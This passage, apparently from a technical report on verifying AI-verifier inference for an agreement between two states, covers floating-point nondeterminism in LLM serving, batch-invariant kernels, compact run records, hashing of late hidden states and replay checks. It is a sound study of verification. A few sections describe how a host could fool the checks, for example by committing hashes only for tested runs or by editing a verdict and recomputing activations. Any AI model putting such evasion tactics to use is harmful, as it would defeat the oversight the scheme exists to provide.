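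The other setting is prefix caching, which reuses stored results when two requests begin with the same text. Turning it on changed the output text for 30 to 52 per cent of prompts. It also makes a run harder to repeat from its record. If the AI verifier's instructions were already in the cache, an earlier request computed the stored results, perhaps at a different batch size. To get the same bits, the checker has to repeat that part of the earlier request too. A host could avoid this by switching off prefix caching for the AI verifier, but the verifier would run more slowly.

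### Runs that differ despite a complete record

Atomic additions can't be repeated from any practical record, because the record would have to include the order in which they happened. In Cankaya's tests, only the compressed Qwen3-8B with the ExLlama kernel and Kimi-K2-Thinking were non-deterministic, both because of the conversion of compressed weights.

Cooper and colleagues measured how unstable such kernels can be by running a split-K matrix multiplication with atomic additions 50 times for each of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. In 15 of the combinations, all 50 results were different. A version that added the partial sums in a fixed order gave the same result every time and was typically about 4 per cent faster. An agreement could therefore ban atomic additions in this operation with little or no loss of speed.

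Other exceptions have no known mechanism. Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 at temperature 0, with one prompt in the batch. With an attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, four runs of the same set-up produced two different texts. At token 280, one logit had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. The runs became bit-identical when the researchers switched off the cuDNN kernel, but they didn't establish what inside the kernel had varied.

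The four stray comparisons out of 20 in *Seal, Then Sample* (September 2026) also remain unexplained. That experiment ran a small model, TinyLlama, on a consumer GPU, using the project's own software, which does much of its arithmetic in integers. It is therefore weak evidence of how often vLLM's results would vary. But nobody knows whether a more detailed record would have helped, because the kernel responsible hasn't been identified.

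The parties can guard against such surprises by repeating a run on the agreed set-up before they rely on it. If a fifth of repeats differ, as in *Seal, Then Sample*, 20 repeats have about a 99 per cent chance of showing a difference. If only 0.86 per cent differ, the parties need about 350 repeats for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

### A date that looked like hardware noise

A difference in the input can also look like a difference in the hardware. Cooper and colleagues gave the same questions to Llama-3.2 on three types of GPU. The model's template inserts the date into the hidden instructions before each question, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, runs that were supposed to be identical had different inputs. Up to 37.6 per cent of the questions appeared to get different answers on different GPUs, in a comparison that would otherwise have shown no divergence. Repeats with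 different seeds seemed to diverge too. After finding the cause, the researchers fixed the date for all the experiments they reported.

The two states could easily make the same mistake. If the company runs the AI verifier late in the evening and a state repeats the request the next morning, the facility's records and the question will be the same, but the full input will differ. The difference would be visible in a list of the token numbers that entered the model, but not in a record of only the user's text and the template's name.

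### Teacher-forced replay

A checker can try to repeat a run by giving the model the recorded prompt and letting it write a new reply. This works if every bit matches, but after one changed token the checker is soon comparing two unrelated texts. When Cooper and colleagues regenerated answers on different GPUs in BF16, most diverged, and those that did diverged after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and the test. In a 600-token reply, most of the text would come after that point and be useless for the check.

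Teacher-forced replay avoids this by feeding the host's reported tokens back into the model. Suppose the host reported "consistent" at token 103, but rounding makes "unusual" the model's top choice in the replay. The checker records the mismatch and feeds in "consistent" before computing token 104. Every later position then has the same preceding text as in the host's run, so one flipped token counts as one mismatch instead of 500.

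Checking a recorded reply also takes less time than generating it again, because the checker can process the prompt and reply together in a single prefill pass. For the typical request, that means one pass over 6,000 tokens instead of a prefill pass and about 600 decode steps. Karvonen and colleagues say that prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode. The pass produces logits for every position, which the checker can combine with the recorded seed to work out which token the host should have drawn there.

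A single pass can't reproduce the exact bits of the host's decode steps, though. In the replay, the request contributes 6,000 rows at once instead of one row per step, so cuBLAS will probably use different kernels and the attention kernel may group its sums differently. Cankaya tested whether a one-pass replay could reveal the host's decode batch size, with both runs on A100s. It couldn't, because the discrepancy with a wrong batch size was no larger than the usual difference between prefill and decode.

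For a bit-exact check, the checker has to feed in the host's tokens one at a time, with the recorded number of requests in every pass. This is slower than checking all the tokens in a single pass. If the checker tests only one request from a batch of 41 and fills the other 40 places with dummy text, it also wastes most of its computation. Cankaya suggests recording whole batches so that a checker can test all 41 requests together. Each request then takes about as much computation as it did for the host.

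### The size of the record

For a request with a 5,400-token prompt and a 600-token reply, the tokens take up most of the record. At four bytes each, the 6,000 token IDs need 24,000 bytes. A two-byte batch size for each of the about 600 forward passes adds 1,200 bytes. The seed, the sampling settings, the hash of the configuration file and the hash of one activation add perhaps 150 more, for a total of about 25 kilobytes.

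If the passes mix prefill and decode, the host must also record the phase and length of every request in each pass. At eight bytes per request per pass, the log for 41 requests over 600 passes takes 197 kilobytes. The 41 requests can share this log, which adds about five kilobytes per request and brings the total for each to 30 kilobytes.

These records are small even for a large service. OpenRouter handles about two trillion tokens a day, according to figures Cankaya cites. At 25 kilobytes for every 6,000 tokens, the records would take up a little over eight terabytes a day, which would fit on one large hard drive.

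Storing the activations would take far more space. Qwen3-4B produces 2,560 numbers for each token after each of its 36 blocks. In BF16, these numbers alone take up 1.1 gigabytes for a 6,000-token request, about 44,000 times the size of the record.

### Hashing one late hidden state

Cankaya's solution is to store a hash of a single activation near the end of the computation, such as the last layer's hidden state at the last token. In Qwen3-4B this activation is 5,120 bytes, which the common hash function SHA-256 reduces to 32 bytes.

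The final layer's hidden state at the last token can represent the whole run because it depends on every earlier token. Attention in that layer uses stored results for those tokens, which the model computed from the previous layer's hidden states. Those hidden states depended on earlier tokens in the same way, back to the input. If the host dropped a page of the facility's records or used different weights, the change would spread to thousands of numbers in later layers. At least one bit of the final hidden state would almost certainly differ, so the hash wouldn't match.

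The hash can't detect a change that leaves the final hidden state the same. Rounding sometimes removes a small difference, and two batch sizes in the same equivalence class give the same hash. In a mixture-of-experts model, the host could alter an expert that no token used, and the hash would stay the same.

A hash also doesn't show how close two results were, so it is useful only when the checker can reproduce every bit. The state with A100s would need either software that imitates the H100's rounding or a fingerprint that tolerates small differences.

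The host should commit to the hash before it learns which runs the checker will test. Otherwise it could use a cheaper model for everything and compute the correct hash only for the runs being tested. *Seal, Then Sample* uses the same order with a different kind of commitment. It divides TinyLlama's computation into 47 chunks and fixes the values at every boundary between them before selecting the chunks to check. A commitment doesn't show that the values were correct, so someone still has to repeat the computation.

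A matching hash doesn't prove that the model wrote the reply. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a host can write any text it likes, run the correct model over it and record the activations. The host could change a verdict from "violation" to "compliant" and still produce a matching hash. To catch the edit, the checker has to recompute the logits at the verdict and confirm that the recorded seed and sampling settings lead to "compliant".

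## Kernels whose results do not depend on the batch

A checker with a log of batch sizes can repeat a run, but only by rebuilding the host's batches. Batch-invariant kernels make this unnecessary because they produce the same bits for a request in a batch of one as in a batch of 41. The state with H100s could therefore re-run the AI verifier's request in a batch of its own. The host has to use these kernels for the original run too. They often add numbers in a different order from ordinary kernels, so a batch-invariant re-run generally won't match a report that the host produced without them.

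Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, give a formal definition. Let K be a kernel and x one request's data, and let B and B′ be any two batches that contain x, at positions i and j. K is batch-invariant if, for every such x, B and B′,

K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ

in every bit. The two batches may differ in size, in their other contents and in the position of x, but the chip and the software must be the same.

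Many operations in a language model already meet this definition because they process each number separately. Thinking Machines redesigned the three that add many numbers together: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

### RMSNorm

RMSNorm is the step that rescales activations between layers. For a token with activations x₁ to x_d, it computes

yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

where the weights wᵢ are fixed by training. Only the sum of squares depends on the order of addition. A batch is a matrix with one row of activations per token, and the batch-invariant kernel gives each row to a single core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more rows than cores, each core takes several rows in turn, and the order within a row stays the same.

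Small batches are the hard case. If each core handled one row, a batch of eight rows would leave 124 of an H100's 132 cores idle, so an ordinary kernel would split each row among several cores, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines suggests accepting the idle cores, since a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

The alternative is to split every row in the same way at every batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. A kernel that always computes (a + b) + (c + d) gives the same bits in any batch. But a large batch already has enough rows to keep every core busy, so splitting them only adds the work of combining the halves.

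### Matrix multiplication

The simplest batch-invariant matrix multiplication uses one kernel configuration for every batch size. The tile size and the tensor-core instruction never change, and one core adds up all K products for each number in its tile. In the earlier example of 256 + 1 + 1 + 1, this kernel would return 256 every time, instead of 256 in one batch and 258 in another. The exact sum is 259, so batch invariance doesn't make the answer more accurate.

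This design gives up split-K, which ordinary libraries switch on and off as the batch changes, and stream-K, which balances the load by splitting the sums differently for different tiles. With stream-K, a request's result can change just because the request moves to another row of the same batch.

The configuration can still vary from layer to layer. The weights determine K and the width of the output and are the same for every batch, so a kernel can use one tile size for a narrow layer and another for a wide one. Split-K helps most when the output has few rows and few columns. Language models have fairly wide layers, which limits the slowdown from giving it up.

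Thinking Machines measured a performance loss of about 20 per cent compared with cuBLAS. The loss was largest for very small batches, because the fixed instruction was too large for them and they produced too few tiles to occupy the chip.

### Attention

For each earlier token, the KV cache holds a key and a value. Attention uses the key to score how relevant that token is, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores. The order of this sum must not depend on the batch size or on how the server divided the text. The result for the 1,000th token must be the same whether the other 999 are already in the cache, as in decode, or the model processes all 1,000 together, as in prefill.

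Some attention kernels sum over cached and new tokens separately, which is why the 128-token text in the earlier example could take either four blocks or five. The first change in the batch-invariant redesign is to write the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel runs. The kernel then reads all 128 tokens as one continuous list in four blocks, however many are new.

The redesign also changes how cores share a long sum. Leaving cores idle, as in RMSNorm, would add a lot of time here, because attention over a very long text can be slow even for a single request. Ordinary kernels therefore work out how many splits would fill the chip and divide the cached tokens evenly. With 1,000 cached tokens, the kernel might make four splits of 250 on a quiet server and two splits of 500 on a busy one, so the rounding changes with the load.

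Always making four splits wouldn't solve the problem. If the server processed the same token in a pass that also included 200 later ones, the kernel would divide 1,200 tokens into four splits of 300, and every boundary would move.

Thinking Machines fixes the size of each split instead of the number of splits. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form splits of 256, 256, 256 and 232. The grouping is the same whether four cores share the splits on a quiet server or one core works through all of them on a busy server. Later tokens fill the last split and then start a fifth, without moving the earlier boundaries.

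The server has to respect these boundaries when it cuts a long prompt into chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example from SGLang, another widely used open-source inference program. Two prompts of 6,000 tokens each arrive together, the chunk limit is 8,192 tokens and the split size is 2,048. SGLang would normally fill the first chunk with all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. That cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second split, at a point that depends on the length of the first prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so it puts 2,048 tokens of the second prompt in the first chunk and leaves the rest for the next.

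### The first versions and their cost

Thinking Machines added its kernels to vLLM in September 2025 and timed how long Qwen3-8B took to generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. Default vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds. The same kernels made all 1,000 replies about Richard Feynman identical.

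SGLang released its own deterministic mode later that month. LMSYS tested it by running 256 requests through Qwen3-8B at three text lengths. With the two faster attention kernels, the mode slowed inference by an average of 34 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the improved Thinking Machines version. Much of SGLang's speed came from CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernel launches and replay it with one command. LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging.

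*LLM-42* reports a much larger slowdown for the Thinking Machines matrix multiplication kernel. On one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, while cuBLAS reached 527. The paper attributes the gap partly to the lack of split-K and partly to features of newer chips that cuBLAS uses and this kernel doesn't. Thinking Machines had also described its kernel as unoptimised. Much of the slowdown may therefore come from early code rather than from batch invariance.

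Batch-invariant kernels slow every request in a shared batch, even if only one request needs them. *LLM-42* measured a total of 931 tokens per second for eleven requests run together. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the batch-invariant kernels, and the total fell to 415. A host could avoid this by running the AI verifier on a separate server.

### How DeepSeek-V4 reduced the cost

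In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for a family of large mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek wanted training and inference to produce the same bits, which makes faults easier to trace. It reports "minimal" overhead for the kernels overall and "negligible" overhead for attention during decoding.

DeepSeek's decode attention assigns each whole text to one core instead of using ordinary splits. This works well as long as every core has a text to process. If a chip with 132 cores receives 140 texts, the first 132 occupy every core, but the remaining eight leave 124 cores idle.

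DeepSeek wrote a second kernel for this last, partly filled round. It uses several cores per text and adds the numbers in the same order as the first kernel. Using more cores doesn't have to change the order. One core can compute (a + b) + (c + d) alone, or two cores can compute a + b and c + d at the same time and then combine them, with the same bits as the result. The cores exchange their partial results through fast on-chip memory, so sharing the work adds little time.

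For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with DeepGEMM, its own open-source library, and dropped split-K in most cases. DeepSeek says other optimisations made up for the lost performance, so the new kernels match or beat ordinary split-K in most major scenarios.

One small component has only 24 output columns and still needs split-K at very small batch sizes. In that case, the kernel saves each partial total separately and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order, which makes the result repeatable. To make it batch-invariant as well, the first kernel would have to divide the sum at the same points in every batch.

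DeepSeek's account of these kernels contains no timings, but *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for DeepSeek's claim about matrix multiplication. It put DeepGEMM into otherwise standard inference software, along with batch-invariant kernels for adding results across GPUs. GPU time per output token rose by 0.6 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. On this evidence, a well-optimised batch-invariant matrix multiplication adds very little GPU time.

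### Support in vLLM and SGLang

By late 2026, both programs offered a batch-invariant mode that a host can turn on with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as a beta and lists tested models from more than a dozen families, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. vLLM's mode at first required an NVIDIA H- or B-series chip, but it now also runs on the A100 and on some AMD and Intel chips. vLLM also has a version for Huawei's Ascend chips, which could matter if one of the rival states can't buy American hardware.

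SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists support for NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Ascend hardware. The deterministic mode also supports prefix caching with most of its attention kernels.

Qin and colleagues tested both modes on an H200 by comparing complete sets of logits bit for bit. They varied the batch, the size of the prompt chunks and whether they used cached prompts. They also compared generating tokens one at a time with running a single prefill pass over the same text. The table shows how many comparisons matched.

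| Software and attention kernel | Model | Batch | Chunks | Prefill and decode | Cached prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM default, FlashAttention-3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
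| SGLang deterministic, Triton | Llama-3.1-8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3 | Gemma3-4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | Gemma3-4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

The Llama results make checking easier. When prefill and decode give the same bits, the checker can process all 6,000 tokens of a typical request in one pass, rather than feeding in the host's tokens one at a time, and still expect the hash to match. The host can also leave prefix caching on, because cached and freshly computed results are identical.

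The Gemma results show that the same setting can fail on a different model. Some of Gemma's layers use local attention, in which each token attends only to a limited window of earlier text. FlashAttention-3 uses a single length limit for the whole batch to determine whether this window must be enforced, and the result also affects its tile size. A long document from another customer in the same batch can therefore change the rounding of a short request. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, although Gemma 2 is.

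SGLang's Triton kernel passes every batch test on Llama, but it almost never gives the same bits in prefill and decode because it uses a different algorithm for each. A checker who plans to use a single prefill pass should test separately that the two phases agree.

### Costs in 2026

Newer measurements of the built-in modes show larger slowdowns than the first ones did, mainly because they use larger models and busier servers. Zhao and colleagues timed one decode step for 32 requests on Qwen3-235B and found that batch-invariant kernels increased the time from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Attention accounted for 14 milliseconds of the increase and matrix multiplication for most of the rest, while RMSNorm added only 0.2.

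Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.1-70B on four H100s under several loads. Their largest ratios come from overloaded servers, where requests arrive faster than the slower software can handle them, so the queue keeps growing. These results are in the table beside the earlier ones.

| Measured by | Software | Model | What was timed | Time relative to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | vLLM, improved version | Qwen3-8B | 1,000 short replies | 1.6 times |
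| LMSYS | SGLang, first version | Qwen3-8B | 256 requests | 1.3 times on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | Batch-invariant kernels | Qwen3-235B | One decode step | 4.6 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang deterministic mode | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B | Time per output token | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM batch-invariant mode | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B | Time per output token | 2.8 to 10.3 times |
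| Xin and colleagues | Detent | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-70B | Time per output token | 1.0 to 1.2 times |

vLLM's mode is generally slower than SGLang's. Qin and colleagues link SGLang's advantage to DeepGEMM and more efficient attention kernels, while vLLM's mode used a slower matrix multiplication written in Triton, a language for GPU programs.

Detent, the system that Xin and colleagues built, is much faster because it doesn't limit each operation to one conservative kernel. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, but the inference program chooses those settings again for each batch. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, that choice involves 8,076 intermediate values but only 26 final settings, of which three depend on the batch. Detent analyses the selection code to find the smallest set of values that cuts every path from the batch to the settings, in this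 case three values, and fixes them before the server starts.

The software then searches for the permitted values that run fastest on the expected traffic. This search took 10 to 20 minutes per workload. If the traffic changes, the old values still give repeatable results but may be slow. In the worst case, values tuned for short chats took about four times as long to process long documents as values tuned for those documents.

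The host would need to record the fixed values, because a different set can produce different text. A checker can't determine from the source code which settings are interchangeable. Xin and colleagues found that 18 configurations of one mixture-of-experts kernel produced bit-identical results, while two tile widths in an attention kernel produced different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities.

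None of this seems to make the model less accurate. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, changing the load on default SGLang changed the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's response on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. SGLang's deterministic mode gave the same text at every load, and its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of Detent's and the default's, which is within the margin of error.

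How much the slowdown matters depends on what the agreement covers. If a host runs the AI verifier on a few hundred reports a day, even a fourfold slowdown adds little computing time, and the built-in modes are good enough. If the parties want to check everything a data centre does, the host will resist anything that multiplies its costs. The host could use something like Detent or DeepSeek's kernels, or keep ordinary kernels and log the batch sizes as Cankaya proposes. Logging also has the advantage that the results remain evidence of how many requests the host was processing.

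### Testing for batch invariance

AI agents now write GPU kernels. The usual tests compare a kernel's output with a reference answer and accept small differences, so a kernel can pass even if its rounding changes with the batch. Bao and colleagues examined 131 published kernels written by such agents. Batches were relevant to 83 of them, and 19 of those weren't batch-invariant. One of the 19 calculated the number of splits directly from the batch size.

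With two added checks, three kernel-writing agents increased their share of batch-invariant kernels from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent, and the kernels kept about 92 per cent of their speed-up. One check searches the source code for any way the batch size can affect a sensitive setting, such as the number of splits. The other runs the same data in several batches and compares the outputs bit by bit.

The parties to an agreement could run the second check on the whole AI verifier before they rely on it. They should use the exact model and number format, since a mode that works with one model or format can fail with another. Xin and colleagues warn about FP8, an eight-bit format in which the software rescales activations to fit a narrow range. If the scale is computed from the whole batch, an unusually large activation in one customer's request changes the rounding for every request. The result then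 depends on the content of the other requests as well as their number, so dummy text wouldn't reproduce it. Computing a separate scale for each token or fixing the scale in advance avoids this problem.

### Other chips and library versions

Batch-invariant kernels don't produce identical bits on different types of chip. The state with A100s can turn on vLLM's batch-invariant mode, and its own repeated runs should then agree at any batch size. They still won't generally match the host's report, because the two chips' tensor cores round differently even though a split of 256 tokens has the same boundaries on both.

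Software updates can also change results, because a new release may choose a different fixed tile size, or a new compiler may turn the same source code into different instructions. Qin and colleagues formally proved that their engine is batch-invariant, but their guarantee does not cover changes of compiler, kernel configuration or hardware. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version and number format from the guarantee for their engine. The host therefore still has to record everything in its configuration file, including the batch-invariant mode, the attention kernel and the split size. The only numerical item it can leave out is the batch size.

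## Determinism across a whole serving system

On a busy server, other conditions vary besides batch size. As load and free memory change, the server may cut a long prompt into chunks of different lengths, reuse results cached from an earlier request, or discard those results and recompute them. After a restart, it may spread the model over a different number of GPUs. Any of these can change a reply's bits, even if every kernel passes a test that varies only the batch size. The checker then has to reproduce all of these conditions, unless the serving software keeps them from affecting the output.

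### Results that depend on the cache

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of prefix caching by removing batching. The researchers sent requests one at a time, at temperature 0, to vLLM and to llama.cpp, another open-source inference program. The 80 tasks each required several calls to software tools. Every step resent the whole conversation so far, so most of the prompt was usually in the cache. With caching off, repeated runs agreed on every token and every reported probability in all ten combinations of model, number format and software, across 277,280 tokens in total. Turning caching on changed what the model did in 36 to 91 per cent of the tasks, depending on the combination.

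Two runs with caching on could also differ, because the second started with whatever the first had left in the cache. For one compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, 31 of the 80 tasks differed between repeats. Nearly all of these differences came from a second cache in llama.cpp, which keeps whole conversations in the computer's main memory and is on by default. With that cache off, only the first task differed, because the other cache was empty at the start of one run and full at the start of the other. Restoring the cache to the same state before each repeat gave identical results on all 40 test items.

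A checker who has only the request therefore can't be sure of repeating the run. Replaying the server's whole history would work. In one test, a fresh server that received the same requests in the same order reproduced all 100,050 tokens. But the checker would have to see and recompute other customers' requests. Emptying the cache before each request is simpler, provided the software actually empties it. In llama.cpp, the command for erasing the cache reported success, but the server's count of reused tokens showed that the stored results were still there.

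Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with chunked prompts. The 2025 version of vLLM they used split long prompts automatically, and users couldn't turn this off. When GPU memory was short, repeated runs could differ even on a single GPU with batch-invariant kernels. For their largest model, they had to limit one set-up to a single request at a time.

### A definition for the whole system

The earlier definition of batch invariance covers a single kernel, so it can't rule out these failures. Qin and colleagues define determinism for a complete server, using only its outputs. They first fix a configuration, which includes the model's weights, the number formats, and every feature of the hardware and software that affects the numbers. Whenever the server produces a token for a request, it outputs a pair (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the full set of logits and y is the chosen token. Let view(r, T) be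 the list of these pairs for request r during a run T of the server. The server is deterministic if, for any two runs T₁ and T₂ with the same configuration, and any requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (such as the seed),

view(r₁, T₁) ≼ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≼ view(r₁, T₁)

where A ≼ B means that list A matches the beginning of list B in every bit. One list may be shorter because that run stopped earlier.

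The runs may start from any state the server can reach, whatever other requests are in progress and whatever is in the cache. With caching on, llama.cpp fails this definition because its results change with the state, although they were the same when it started from the same state. The definition doesn't mention batches, chunks or caches, so it also covers future ways of rearranging the work. It doesn't require the answers to be right, so a server that always returned zeros would be deterministic, as Qin and colleagues point out.

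Their comparisons of vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 tested this definition with 784 pairs of logits for each combination of model and settings (some of the results appeared in the earlier table). The tests included 32 prompts run alone and in batches of up to eight, and 18 prompts of up to 32,768 tokens cut into chunks of 64 to 1,024 tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode also passed every comparison with the Triton attention kernel, but SGLang's deterministic mode did not. On Gemma3-4B, neither mode passed more than 447 of the 784 comparisons with FlashAttention-3 or Triton, and every combination of mode and kernel failed some comparisons of each of these kinds: batches, chunks, cached prompts, and prefill against decode.

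The software's documentation doesn't reliably identify such failures. SGLang's lists its Triton kernel as supporting prefix caching in deterministic mode, yet cached and fresh results differed in one of 14 comparisons on Llama and five of 14 on Gemma. vLLM's lists one model with local attention as tested, but notes that the testing left out the comparison between prefill and decode.

One obscure cause of differing results is in vLLM's Triton attention kernel. The kernel processes earlier tokens in blocks and keeps a running maximum of their scores, which starts at minus infinity. The way the server divides a prompt can determine whether the kernel processes a block that the current token isn't allowed to use. Processing such a block should have no effect, but it can change the running maximum from minus infinity to zero, which alters the rounding of later steps.

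### How Vosti meets the definition

Qin and colleagues built an inference engine, Vosti, to meet their definition. Vosti may change how it groups tokens and where it stores their data, but it never changes the sequence of floating-point operations for a given position in the text.

Vosti selects its kernels and tile sizes at startup, based only on the model and the hardware. It doesn't change them for batch size or chunk size, or between prefill and decode. If an operation has no approved setting, Vosti does not run it, whereas other software might autotune. Requests can still join and leave the batch at every step, as they do in vLLM.

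The cache also stays on, with stricter rules. Vosti reuses a stored page of results only if the entire text up to that point is the same. It finds candidate pages by hash and then compares the tokens, so it can't confuse two texts that share a hash. Shareable pages are read-only. New results go into private pages, which other requests can use only in later steps, once the computation is complete.

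These rules keep every cached result bitwise identical to a fresh computation of the same text with an empty cache. This is true at the start because the cache is empty. If it is true before a step, the kernels receive the same numbers as in a fresh run and process them in the same order, so the new cache entries and logits also match the fresh run. It is therefore true after every step. Equal logits and equal sampler states give equal tokens, so two runs of the same request stay identical however the server schedules them.

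Software tools checked this argument against the code of the engine and the kernels. The engine has about 14,000 lines, and its proof has about 65,000. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work as specified and that the values attention reads are finite. Vosti doesn't check that these values are finite while running. It also passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, including Gemma3-4B.

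On an H200, Vosti generated tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But it processed prompts more slowly than vLLM or SGLang, and in simulated multi-turn sessions it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang. It runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the models that parties might want to use as an AI verifier.

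### Decoding first and correcting afterwards

Vosti restricts the arithmetic for every token, although rounding rarely changes which token the model picks. *LLM-42*, from Microsoft Research, describes a system that decodes with ordinary fast kernels and corrects only the tokens that differ. The system adapts speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model checks them in one pass. LLM-42 uses the same model for both.

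LLM-42's checking pass is repeatable because its input always has the same shape. In most GPU kernels, the input's shape determines the reduction order, and every row uses the same order, so a token's result doesn't depend on which row it occupies. LLM-42 always replays the same number of tokens, adding dummy tokens if a text ends early, and always runs attention with a single split. This method wouldn't work with kernels that use atomic additions.

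Suppose the AI verifier has written "The power readings" and the replay covers four tokens. If each word is one token, a cycle works as follows:

1. The server decodes three more tokens in whatever batch is running and gets "are unusual for".
2. It runs the model once over "readings are unusual for". The pass predicts the token after each of these words.
3. After "readings" the replay predicts "are", which matches. After "are" it predicts "consistent", but the server had chosen "unusual".
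4. The server keeps "are" and "consistent". It discards "unusual for" and the replay's remaining predictions, because those followed the wrong word.
5. It replaces the KV cache entries for "readings" and "are" with the replay's results, deletes the entries for the discarded words, and continues from "consistent".

If all three tokens had matched, the server would have kept them along with the replay's prediction for the next one. Every replay therefore adds at least one confirmed token, and users see only confirmed tokens. The server replaces the cache entries even when everything matches, because small differences left by ordinary decoding could change a later token. LLM-42 makes prefill repeatable by avoiding arbitrary batching of different prompts, so it doesn't replay the prompt.

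Longer replays take less time per token but waste more work, because the server discards everything after a mismatch. Checking one token took up to 0.75 milliseconds in short replays and 0.05 milliseconds in replays of 512 tokens. The server had to recompute 6.8 per cent of tokens when replays were 32 tokens long and 46 per cent when they were 256 tokens long. LLM-42 therefore combines short replays from several requests into one pass, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

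The researchers measured LLM-42's overhead with Llama-3.1-8B on H100s, using eight workloads of 4,096 requests. When every request had to be deterministic, the server recomputed 11 per cent of the tokens in one workload and less than 2.5 per cent in the other seven. It was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, where it was 6 per cent slower. Its advantage is larger when few requests need determinism. In the earlier test with one deterministic request among eleven, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second, more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode. The prototype pauses all requests during each replay, and it can't share cached prompts between requests.

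A checker should be able to skip the fast decoding. It could process the prompt as the host did, then feed the reported tokens through replays of the agreed shape and expect the same predictions. It would need to know how many tokens per request each replay contains and how many requests are replayed together, but not which batches the host used in the original decoding.

### Checking only the close calls

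MarginGate, built by Chu and colleagues, avoids most of these replays. At each step, the server keeps the token if the gap between the top two logits is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise, a deterministic pass recomputes the step. If the recomputed token is different, the server uses it and replaces the KV cache entry for that step.

The researchers chose τ for each model by raising it until every test text matched a batch-invariant reference. The table shows the results for batches of eight on an A6000 GPU, with their measurements of LLM-42 for comparison.

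| Model | Threshold τ | Steps recomputed (%) | Added time, MarginGate (%) | Added time, LLM-42 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6 | 29.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5 | 84.5 | 72.0 |

MarginGate saves a lot of time for three of the models, almost none for Qwen2.5-7B, and is slower than LLM-42 for the reasoning model. The thresholds are also surprisingly high for identifying near ties. At temperature 1, a gap of 4 means the top token is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up, and a gap of 16 means it is almost nine million times as likely.

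These numbers weaken the case for relying on the threshold. Chu and colleagues measured a maximum logit change of 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a threshold of 2 should have been enough by the earlier 2ε rule, but 1.7 per cent of the texts still differed from the reference. The largest change in a sample of prompts isn't an upper bound for all prompts, and a threshold that worked on one set of mathematics problems could fail on a facility's records. The tests also covered only temperature 0 and models without mixture-of-experts layers.

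MarginGate also works poorly with checks that hash a late hidden state. When it skips a step, the cache keeps numbers that depend on the batch, so the checker can get the same text as the host but a different hash.

### Different numbers of GPUs

A large AI verifier may need several GPUs. If the host and the checker use the same number of GPUs, they only have to combine the GPUs' partial totals in the same order. With two GPUs the order can't matter, because a + b equals b + a even in floating-point arithmetic, but with more than two it can change the result. *LLM-42* explains that in the common ring method, the order depends on a token's position in the batch. In September 2025, LMSYS described SGLang's mode as deterministic only for one or two GPUs. vLLM's batch-invariant mode now uses a fixed order, except for unusual layer sizes that none of its tested models have.

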